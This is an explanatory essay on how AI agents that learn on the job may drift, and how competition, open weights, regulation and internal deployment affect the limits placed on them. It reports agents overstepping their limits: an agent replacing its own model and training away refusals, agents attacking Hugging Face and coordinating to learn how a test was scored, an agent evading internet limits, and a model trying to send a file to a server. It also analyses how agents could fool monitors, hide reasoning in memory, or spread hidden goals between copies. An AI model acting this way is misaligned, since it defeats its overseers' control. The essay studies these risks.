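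Now suppose the incident would do $50 billion of harm in total, most of it to other people. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year, and revenue would have to rise by 10% to match it. If lifting the limit raises revenue by 4%, the company gains a net $300 million on average, even though the total expected harm is more than twice the extra revenue. The 10% figure is only a rough threshold for society, because customers may value a better agent at more than they pay for it.

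The gain to compare with the expected cost is the extra revenue from lifting the limit, not all the revenue from learning. If agents with bounded updates already raise revenue by 7.5% and unbounded ones would raise it by 8%, lifting the limit adds only $50 million, half the expected cost.

The calculation changes when a company has a rival. Suppose two such companies compete, and either could take $500 million of business from the other if it alone lifted its limit. If both lifted their limits, neither would gain customers, but both would run the risk. The table shows the first company's expected result for the year.

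| | Rival keeps its limit | Rival lifts its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its limit | $0 | −$500 million |
| Company lifts its limit | +$400 million | −$100 million |

The company does better by lifting its limit, whatever its rival does. The rival has the same incentive, so both end up $100 million worse off than if both had kept their limits. Both would therefore have good reason to welcome a rule that bound them equally. If the law made each company pay for the full $50 billion of harm, the expected cost would rise to $1 billion, and lifting the limit would lose money in both columns.

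But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If this one is worth $30 billion, a $50 billion claim would bankrupt it and leave the victims $20 billion short. The company's expected loss would be only $600 million, so a 6% revenue gain would cover it.

Real companies don't know that their yearly risk is 2%, and they would learn it only slowly from experience. The extra revenue would show up within months, while a company with a 2% yearly risk has about a 90% chance of going five years without an incident. Managers could easily conclude that the limit had been unnecessary.

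The example could also exaggerate the pressure. Better agents may bring new customers to both companies, so each gains without taking business from the other. If buyers cared enough about reliability, the company that kept its limit on learning could gain instead.

### What could push companies to lift their limits

Competition in coding tools is intense. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) describes Composer 2 as an attempt to keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. After SpaceX bought the company, Cursor (2026) promised customers more capable models at lower cost. According to Engadget, the command-line version of Grok Build, as Cursor is now called, also supports models from Anthropic and Google and some open-weight models, so customers can easily switch models within the same product if one falls behind.

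Training on data from its own customers can give a company an advantage that general models lack. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* reports the view of the engineers involved that a model has limited capacity, so devoting all of it to one job makes the model better at that job and cheaper to run. But rivals can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the training loop for code suggestions. The loop retrains a model as users accept or reject its suggestions, and RLinf recommends deploying the new version if a trial shows a higher acceptance rate. The outline includes no safety test. A conscientious company could add one, but it would then release new versions more slowly than competitors that didn't.

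Learning in the weights could also help a seller keep its customers. A firm that leaves its supplier can take a folder of notes with it, but not what the supplier's private model has learned over two years, and starting again with a competitor would be expensive. This would give suppliers a reason to prefer learning in the weights even where notes worked equally well, although no company has said that it thinks this way.

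None of this shows that a company has removed a limit on drift because a rival did. In its posts, Cursor presents live training as a way to improve the product. The faults it reported were in the reward, not in a limit it had relaxed.

There is better evidence that competition can weaken safety commitments in general. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge wasn't specifically about on-the-job learning, but a company that won't pause development when a rival is close behind might not keep a limit on updates that puts it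 at a disadvantage either. Open-weight developers could add to the pressure, because they may release unbounded agents whatever the large companies decide.

### What could hold companies back

Liability could be the strongest commercial restraint, depending on who pays. Matthan compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the household meter. He would require developers to build safeguards that survive continued learning. Beyond that, he would make the businesses that deploy the agents strictly liable for any harm, however careful they had been.

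In the invented example, this rule might reduce the seller's loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, and a revenue gain of 0.2% would then cover the risk. Pressure for caution would have to come from customers, who might refuse to buy an agent that could ruin them. That works only if they can judge the danger, and the insurance agent in the earlier example would have had difficulty doing so. Wilf-Townsend also doubts that suing people who deliberately misuse an agent would always deter them, since some would be hard to identify and others couldn't pay.

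Companies that handle confidential data have reason to prefer some kinds of learning over others. A law firm won't want its clients' secrets in a model that other firms use, because models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. It might accept a private model, or notes that stay on its own computers. Keeping what the agent learns private limits how far a fault can spread, but it also stops the developer from looking for faults. Notes are also better for privacy because a company can easily delete them when a client leaves.

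The cost of running many different models has a similar effect. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would need at least five specialised chips that hold 200 billion bytes each. When all customers share one model, those chips can handle many requests at once and are rarely idle. Separate versions for 500 companies would need at least 2,500 chips, which a large provider could manage, but versions for three billion people would need 15 billion, which is not feasible.

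Providers can avoid most of this cost by sharing one set of frozen weights and adding a small adapter for each customer, or by storing lessons as text notes. Cost will therefore probably prevent personal assistants from each having their own full model, but it won't bound their updates, because adapters and notes can cause drift too.

Much of today's software for agents also assumes that they learn through text. A product like Grok Build, which lets customers choose among several companies' models, has a practical reason to keep learning in text. A note about a firm's test database can help any of those models, while a change to one model's weights helps only that model. This advantage of text works against the incentive to lock customers in, and it is too early to tell which will prove stronger.

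The pauses of 2026 show that leading companies will sometimes accept delays. After a serious incident involving its agents, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

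These decisions are evidence that companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. But the companies were responding to visible failures, and none was choosing between bounded and unbounded updates for customers. An agent that becomes slightly less honest each week might never cause a failure dramatic enough to make its developer stop.

Some of the companies' leaders also seem to recognise the problem in the two-company example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although he noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. An agreement that leaves out one strong competitor gives the others less protection.

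Companies may also be able to compete without selling unbounded agents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a developer could keep such an agent mostly in-house, give access to a few trusted partners with hard research problems, and regularly sell tested snapshots of it to everyone else. Customers would get much of what the agent had learned, but later, and for most office work a delay of a few weeks would probably matter little. Competition would then put pressure on companies to test snapshots less so they could release them sooner.

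## What changes when anyone can download and retrain the agent?

A company that sells tested snapshots of its agent decides when customers get a new version, and it can withdraw one that turns out badly. If it publishes the model's weights, it gives up both powers. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and connect it to any tools they like, without telling the company.

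### Who enforces the limit?

A developer might design an open-weight agent to stop learning once its KL divergence from the tested checkpoint reaches 0.02 nats. But the program that measures the divergence and stops the training is on the owner's computer, so the limit lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. The owner can raise it to 2 nats, delete the check, or measure divergence from last week's version instead of the tested checkpoint.

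Control over rollback also passes to the owner. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it restored the previous model for everyone in about a day. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. But an individual owner can roll back more easily than a customer of a closed model, because the owner can keep the original weights on a disk for years. The owner can also return to a version with a fault that the developer has since fixed.

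Some owners remove limits on purpose. The YouTuber PewDiePie built Ajax, an always-on assistant for home computers, from one of Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen models. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he used an automatic tool to remove the model's refusals. He says he stopped short of letting it help people harm themselves or others, but it's unclear what limits Ajax has.

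Nous Research, an American laboratory, retrained a larger Qwen model to stop it giving answers that favour the Chinese government. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% in the laboratory's own test. The retraining used about 52.8 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training, and the model could still do an agent's work. Many people would welcome this change, but Nous's explanation that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away" applies just as well to safety training.

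Other owners want to keep the safeguards but lose them by accident. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, retraining on harmless material weakened refusals, and a small firm that retrains an open-weight model every week may have nobody to check for this. A limit on drift would help such a firm even though it can't be enforced. The developer could publish the tested checkpoint with safety tests and a program that compares each new version with the original. Most careful owners would probably run these checks. Someone who wants a harmful agent would not, so protection against deliberate misuse has to survive retraining by a hostile owner.

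### An agent that replaced its own model

The agent itself may decide to retrain. In September 2026 Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, described such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. Irregular used one copy of an open-weight model to run a coding agent and another to run an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same checkpoint. Companies that host their own models might well choose this arrangement, since it lets them use one capable model for several jobs.

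The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. The model had never seen kelp and scored 0% on test queries. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled their queries, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, tools for testing it, the model's weights, training software and the means to deploy a new model.

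The agent traced the wrong answers to the shared model, retrained it and put the new version into service. This changed the application, as intended, but also the model behind every future copy of the coding agent. An engineer with the same instruction might have taken the same ordinary steps, but nobody had decided that the company should replace the model it was running.

Irregular varied the conditions and found that agents proposed retraining more often when they had the weights and training tools available, and less often when the application's code offered a clear way to fix the problem. More capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the process and producing a working replacement, a practical barrier that better models will probably lower.

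Irregular had planted six made-up pieces of private information in the training material, according to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*. As a side effect of the retraining, the new model could reproduce three of them (an access key, an email address and a home address) without seeing the original material. An agent that repairs a model by retraining it on customers' records could therefore expose those records to everyone who uses the model.

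In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent wrote a program to generate training examples instead of asking the model for answers it would have refused to give. After training on these examples, the model no longer refused.

These experiments show that an agent can do this, but not how often it would happen in a real company. Irregular gave the agent every permission it needed, and an invented language is an unusually good reason to retrain because the model can't already know it. In the refusal test, the agent was removing something its instructions had described as a fault. It would be more worrying if an agent removed a safeguard against dangerous requests while fixing an unrelated problem, but neither test examined that.

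The experiment still exposes a gap in ordinary access controls. A company may reasonably let its agent both train models and release software, without noticing that the two permissions together allow the agent to replace itself. Irregular recommends that companies decide in advance whether changing the model is part of the agent's job, and separately test and approve any model that results. An owner could also store the weights where the agent can read but not overwrite them. Agents that use a closed model through its developer's service can't replace it this way, because neither they nor the customer can access the weights.

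### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If owners can undo safety training, a developer might try to keep the model from ever learning the most dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about subjects related to biological weapons.

Their filter first searched every document for a list of specialised terms and accepted the more than 90% that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then classified the rest. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computing power used in training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse than one trained on unfiltered data on questions about the dangerous subjects, and about equally well on tests of general knowledge.

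O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Harmless retraining can also break safeguards by accident. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up, but it left the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects unchanged.

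Three hundred million tokens is not much, and someone who can run a hundred training steps can usually run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to obtain. The collection they used and its tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, although it covers only relatively harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Their models were weak by 2025 standards, and most of the testing used multiple-choice questions. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it still knows.

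Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and some of the resulting models became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. A model can be rude or obey a harmful request without such specific knowledge. Filtering therefore offers little protection against the dishonesty or flattery that an agent might learn on the job.

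### How a learning agent could get the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with passages containing the answers, the models did well. An agent that saves what it reads can keep such passages for later sessions, so learning through notes gets around the filter without changing the weights.

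Adding circuit breaking helped because it made the models bad at using the passages, even when the passages contained the answer. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the model and gave it the passages. An agent that keeps notes and trains on its own work routinely does the equivalent of both, but this would threaten the defences only if its work involved the dangerous subjects.

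An agent with an ordinary job is unlikely to read as much specialised biology as the filtered models withstood. Even at a million tokens a day, it would need ten months. An agent in a virology laboratory might read that much for legitimate reasons, and a hostile owner could choose what an agent reads.

O'Brien and colleagues raise a reasonable objection to worrying about the passages. If an agent can find the information with a search, so can the person using it, and the agent adds little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that has studied a subject for months, connected hundreds of papers and learned from its mistakes. Aether's *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar distinction. Current models can look up what developers withheld from them, but they can absorb and combine only a limited amount of it in a context window, while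 a good on-the-job learner could absorb much more.

The Aether researchers regard filtering training data as the strongest current defence against hostile retraining, but doubt that it will protect agents that learn in use. They have the same concern about filtering out information on how an AI might deceive its overseers, since an agent could later read about the latest monitoring methods online. Filtering the agent's saved notes could help, but the owner of a downloaded agent can switch that filter off.

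### Would closed developers have to follow?

The Aether researchers worry that unbounded open agents could lead closed developers to drop their own limits. This concern depends on those agents performing much better than bounded ones. Closed developers do have an incentive to match a rival, but an open agent would first have to overcome a disadvantage.

Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2024, put the lag at six to twelve months, and it may be shorter now. If the lag is four months, an open agent would give customers better work than a closed one only if it gained more from unbounded learning than closed models gain from four months of general progress. It would also have to make up for what the closed agent learns through notes in the meantime. A shorter lag makes the threat more serious, because even a small advantage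 from learning could then be enough for the open agent to overtake the closed one.

An advantage of that size looks possible on narrow tasks. Like Hebbar and colleagues' system, the agent in *SIA-W* gained from changing its weights as well as its software. It scored 16 percentage points higher in legal classification than an agent that changed only its software, though that task has a fixed set of right answers.

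The evidence is weaker for agents that alter their weights without ordinary training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) describes one. The Rio Times reports that, in the main series of eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit in five and submitted an edit in the other three, two of which produced a clear gain. The loop ran on one graphics chip in a few hours, so many people could afford to repeat it. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

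Neither experiment tested an open agent with unbounded learning against a leading closed agent with bounded learning on a real job, which is the comparison that would matter to customers. Until an open agent wins such a comparison, closed developers seem to have little reason to abandon their limits. Pressure to do so will probably appear first in specialised work with plenty of feedback, where firms already pay startups such as Trajectory to retrain open-weight models. A closed developer could respond there by offering each customer a separately tested adapter while keeping the limit on its main product.

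The supply of strong open-weight models may also shrink. Chinese companies publish many of the most popular ones. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced its Hy4 model's ability to attack computer systems before releasing it. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the draft might also restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If the best models stay closed, open agents will have to be built on weaker ones. The models already published will remain available, and people who have copies can keep retraining them.

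### What open release is good for

Openness also has safety benefits, the clearest being that outsiders can examine the model. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use outside tools. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, critics thought the model had probably learned to do this from practice exercises that stored files on Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model by typing the start of a network command for it to finish, which doesn't show how often the model would do this unprompted.

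Cohere is a potential competitor of Alibaba, so its account needed checking. Cohere published the raw records of its tests when developers asked for more evidence, and anyone who doubted them could download the same model and repeat the tests. Customers of a closed model usually have to rely on the developer's account, or on the few testers the developer lets in.

Access to the weights matters even more for an agent that learns. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of a model's answers alone can establish how it will behave after an update. Independent researchers who have the weights can run trial updates and observe how the model's behavior changes. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models for this kind of work.

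Local control is also valuable. A hospital can run an agent on its own computers, so patients' records can stay in the building. It can keep the version its staff have tested as long as it works, even if the developer has replaced it, and it can correct biases the developer introduced, as Nous did. A hospital that never retrains its downloaded model may have a better-bounded agent than a hospital whose supplier updates a closed model every few hours.

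Another argument for open weights is political. If a handful of companies ran all the learning agents, they would hold what those agents had learned from millions of workplaces and could change everyone's agent at once. Open weights let universities, small firms and governments build agents that don't depend on those companies. The benefit is smaller if most of these agents are built on the same few base models, since they may share hidden faults.

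But nobody can monitor how people use downloaded copies. A developer that runs its own model can close a criminal's account, but it can't stop the criminal from using a downloaded copy. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. An agent that learned from each attack could be more useful to such hackers than a frozen one, and its developer couldn't find out what it had learned.

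Whether the benefits of openness outweigh the added risk from learning depends on what the model can do before anyone retrains it. For a small model that helps with email, they seem to. Before publishing a much stronger model, a developer would have to estimate how dangerous it could become after determined retraining, which can't be determined by testing only the published checkpoint.

### What the EU asks of people who retrain a model

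The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it. Someone who retrains the model can become a provider too. Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers this to happen only when the modification is significant, which roughly means that the retraining used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

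The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification, and include documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original is among the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

This approach suits a company that buys thousands of chips and retrains a model over several months, but it works very poorly for an agent that learns a little every day. Suppose the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, and retraining takes about as much computing power per token as the original training did. The threshold is then 5 trillion tokens. An agent that trained on 10 million tokens every night would need almost 1,400 years to reach it, even if regulators added all its updates together. Nous changed a model's political answers with about a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

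The computing power used to retrain a model indicates how much work went into the change, but even a small amount of retraining can remove a refusal or add a dangerous skill. In Mint, Rahul Matthan cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model with only a billion weights wrote its own training notes and trained on them. It then solved over 70% of a set of test puzzles, up from none.

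A lower threshold would catch more of these changes, but also many harmless ones. If it covered every firm that trained a model on its own invoices, regulators would receive a large number of documents about accounting. They could instead ask owners to retest a model once it reached a drift limit, whatever the retraining cost. But owners would have to measure the drift themselves, and regulators have no practical way to inspect a copy on someone's home computer.

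The Act's rules for high-risk systems avoid part of this problem because they depend on what a system is for. Once the rules take effect, a firm that turns a downloaded model into a recruitment tool will have to meet them, however little it retrained the model.

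## What are the risks when a learning agent is used only inside the company that built it?

An agent that never leaves its developer's servers should be much easier to control than one that runs on home computers, since regulators can't inspect them all. One company runs every copy, sets the limits on learning and can return them all to the tested checkpoint at once. However, people outside the company can rarely check whether it does any of this, and the agent's job may include building the company's next model.

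### An agent the public never sees

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the Aether researchers suggest an arrangement in which a developer shares its unbounded agent only with a few trusted partners and sells tested snapshots of it to customers. The developer would release new snapshots as often as thorough testing allowed, and each would take over the previous one's work without customers having to change anything.

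This scenario assumes that open-weight rivals don't push companies to sell unbounded agents, and that regulators don't object to a wide gap between the agents companies use internally and the ones they sell. The Aether researchers are unsure how likely the scenario is, and want more research on whether the danger will come mainly from internal or external use.

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes a more secretive version. In January 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an agent, Agent-2, whose training never really finishes. Every day, OpenBrain updates the agent's weights using data that the previous day's version generated. With Agent-2, the company improves its algorithms three times as fast. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection, although the tests don't show whether it would try.

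OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know everything it can do. A month later the spies steal its weights, so keeping the agent inside the company has not stopped others from getting it.

Nothing in the story limits how far Agent-2 can move from an earlier tested version, so its updates are unbounded in the sense used here. But OpenBrain chooses the training tasks and filters the data, which gives it more control over what Agent-2 learns than a company has when its agent learns from customers. *AI 2027* presents its account of 2027 as much less certain than its forecast up to 2026, and the story illustrates the risk but is not evidence for it.

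Releasing regular snapshots would give the public some of the benefits of internal learning but would do little to protect the company itself. Suppose that testing takes six weeks and the company releases a snapshot every eight weeks. The public version is six weeks old when released and fourteen weeks old when the next one replaces it. The company's staff work with a newer version that hasn't been through the full tests. If research speeds up but testing doesn't, the agent will change more in the same few weeks, and the gap in ability between the two versions will grow.

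### What changes when the agent stays inside

Internal use removes several of the dangers described earlier. Strangers can't teach the agent to post racist messages, as they did with Tay, and criminals can't open accounts. A fault such as GPT-4o's flattery can't reach hundreds of millions of people. The company also knows who its users are, can record everything the agent does, and can stop every copy from learning if something goes wrong.

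But an internal agent often has much more access. A customer-service agent that drifts might grant bad refunds, while one that works on AI research can change code, training data and safety tests. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's stock market filing, that Claude increasingly runs experiments, processes training data and automates safety audits. An agent that had drifted could therefore affect the tests meant to detect its drift. Even without planning to, an agent that had become careless about a certain kind of fault might write audits that overlook it.

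Rollback also becomes less effective. Suppose an agent drifts in March, produces training data for the next model in April, and the company discovers the problem in May. Restoring the tested checkpoint repairs the agent but not the new model, which has already learned from the data. The company would have to work out which data was affected and might have to repeat an expensive training run, so it could be tempted to decide that the data was probably fine.

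An internal agent also has fewer users who might notice a problem that the tests missed, as the public did with GPT-4o. It might have a few thousand users, most of whom use it for similar work and depend on it to meet their deadlines.

### How much work agents already do

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work measured had reached AL5.

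In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Rai reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, first exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, in April. By September, the value of that use was more than 250 times its January level.

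These figures come from the company, and the list price of the work is a poor measure of how useful it was. The figures also don't show that the agents' weights change as they work. Many of the agents probably pass lessons to one another through shared code and saved instructions, which would make them learners in the broad sense, but a company can run many agents without letting any of them drift far.

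Human attention is already scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on development. These delays slow the company down, but they help safety because an agent can't act on a bad lesson while it waits for a person. A company under pressure to work faster has a strong reason to remove them, and could more easily justify doing so if the agent had learned the job well.

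### Supervising an agent that learns

Anthropic relies heavily on automatic monitoring. Mint reports that a monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. The monitor examined more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system looks for problems afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people.

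Thirty thousand agents running day and night would do about five million hours of work a week, so people would see roughly one case for every 100,000 hours. That may be enough if the automatic systems choose those cases well, but this is hard to do if the agents' behaviour keeps changing.

The Aether researchers discuss this problem in terms of AI control, a set of methods meant to keep an agent's work safe even if the agent can't be trusted. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model that the developer trusts checks the work of a stronger one. The developer would want to keep the monitor's weights fixed and show it little of the agent's memory, since changing the weights or exposing the monitor to that memory could make it less trustworthy. The agent must also not learn from the monitor's decisions, because that would train it to get past the monitor. At the rate Anthropic reported, a group of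 agents that shared every blocked action as a lesson would gain more than 21,000 examples a month of what the monitor rejects.

In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is as capable as the agent but no more trustworthy. Developers can test the monitor by staging misbehaviour and checking whether it raises the alarm. This becomes difficult when the agents have months of shared memories, because a staged case without the right history may look fake. If the monitor can read a memory bank that people can't, an agent could leave a signal there telling the monitor to ignore something, but without that access the monitor knows less than the agent it checks.

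An opaque memory bank could also hide the agent's reasoning. Monitors often read the text that a model writes while it works through a problem. An agent that could store and retrieve its thoughts without writing text could do any amount of reasoning and leave the monitor nothing to read. In the hypothetical future that *AI 2027* describes, Agent-2's successor has this kind of memory, stored as lists of numbers and shared among many agents.

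Some methods would still work with on-the-job learning after a small change. In resampling, the developer rejects an output that a monitor has flagged and has the agent try again. The agent could wait to update until the monitor has approved an output, so that it never learns from rejected work. The Aether researchers don't expect this to reduce performance much. A company that uses its agent internally can readily adopt such a rule because it controls the whole learning process, although the rule might be harder to apply to an agent that largely directed its own learning.

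### Goals that spread after the tests

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* applies Mallen's argument about goals passing between copies to companies' risk reports on their own models. Those reports commonly rely on tests run before deployment, but a model could start with mostly harmless aims and acquire dangerous ones while working, perhaps when given an unusually ambitious task. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for an AI system to start working consistently against its developer in the near future.

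An agent might first develop a dangerous goal after testing. It would then have no such goal to conceal during the tests, whereas a model that already had one, which is the more familiar worry, would have to hide it through most of its training and testing. Suppose one ambitious task in a million leads an agent to adopt a dangerous goal. Ten thousand test tasks would have about a 1% chance of revealing this, but if a company's 30,000 agents each did ten ambitious tasks a day, an agent would adopt such a goal about every three days.

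Most of those cases would probably have no lasting effect. To spread, the goal has to reach other copies, for instance through shared code or files, or through an agent tampering with the systems that run the others. Redwood Research thinks this is still quite unlikely, because current agents are unreliable and poor at long-term planning and concealment. Its nearest real example is a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. That persona was crude, public and easy to notice, so it is weak evidence that a hidden long-term goal could spread inside a company.

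The comparison of company documents found little discussion of the problem.

| Document | Treatment of goals that spread during use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos risk report | Discusses the risk well, but leaves it out of the overall assessment |
| Meta, Muse Spark report | Assesses the general risk of losing control, but doesn't mention spread |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | Gives useful evidence on matters such as monitoring, but doesn't mention spread |
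| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis of losing control, though another company paper mentions "goal drift" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis of losing control |

Companies have since replaced these models, and later reports may be better. The review was also based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what their safety staff consider.

Anthropic's main reason for not worrying was that Mythos couldn't plan carefully enough to spread a goal without somebody noticing. Redwood Research largely agrees, but expects that reason to stop holding as models improve. Anthropic could argue that if earlier models didn't spread bad goals, a slightly better one probably won't either. This argument is reasonable when models change slowly, but much weaker when earlier models failed to spread goals because they lacked skill, since each new model is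 more skilled.

Redwood Research wants companies to treat spread between copies as a separate risk in their reports, and to assess whether a model's aims will stay stable throughout its use. A report that describes only an agent's first day would be of little use by the end of the month if the agent's updates are unbounded.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

Three episodes at OpenAI show how internal testing and training can go wrong, although none of them clearly involved on-the-job learning.

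In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. After a short investigation of its own, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some training.

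A test like this normally leaves the model's weights fixed, so drift in the weights is an unlikely explanation. The shared messages are closer to on-the-job learning, because one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did. The messages would have counted as shared updates if the agents had kept them for later tasks. But the harm came during a single test, from agents that could reach outside systems and one another, so a limit on week-to-week drift would probably not have prevented it.

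Supervision was also slow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as it did in this case, where the victim was another company.

On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. The concern was the model's abilities and doesn't seem to have involved learning during use. The case is still a useful precedent because a company that delays only the public release of a dangerous model can leave its own staff and systems exposed to it.

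The September incident is closer to the subject. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing American government websites during the summer.

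The agent was in training, so its weights were presumably changing, but the changes may not have caused the behaviour, since the model might have done the same thing on the first day. OpenAI could test saved versions from before and during the run many times in the same situation. If the later versions broke the rules more often, training would be a likely cause. If all of them broke the rules equally often, the fault was there from the start, and better barriers would help the company more than a limit on updates.

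All three episodes are therefore better evidence about access and supervision than about drift. They are still relevant to learning agents, which would need at least as much access to do research. A company that struggles to contain a model during a test of a few days would probably find it harder to contain one that had been learning about the company's systems for months.

### How much can outsiders see?

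METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an unusually close view of internal use. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the work took 11 weeks. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

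A rough calculation allows a comparison with Agent-2. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. If compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to produce METR's central estimate, because 0.5 + (0.5 × 2.8) = 1.9. If AI caused only slightly more than half of that acceleration in algorithms, it would account for a speed-up of about 1.9. Agent-2's speed-up in the story is three. The two measures aren't the same and the uncertainty is large, but Anthropic may not be far behind the fictional company.

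It seems to have achieved this without an agent that updates every night. The gains came from several unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. These are separate rounds of training, but if the rounds keep getting shorter, the result will look more and more like continual learning, as HunterJay argued. Whether the updates are bounded will then depend on what the company compares each new model with.

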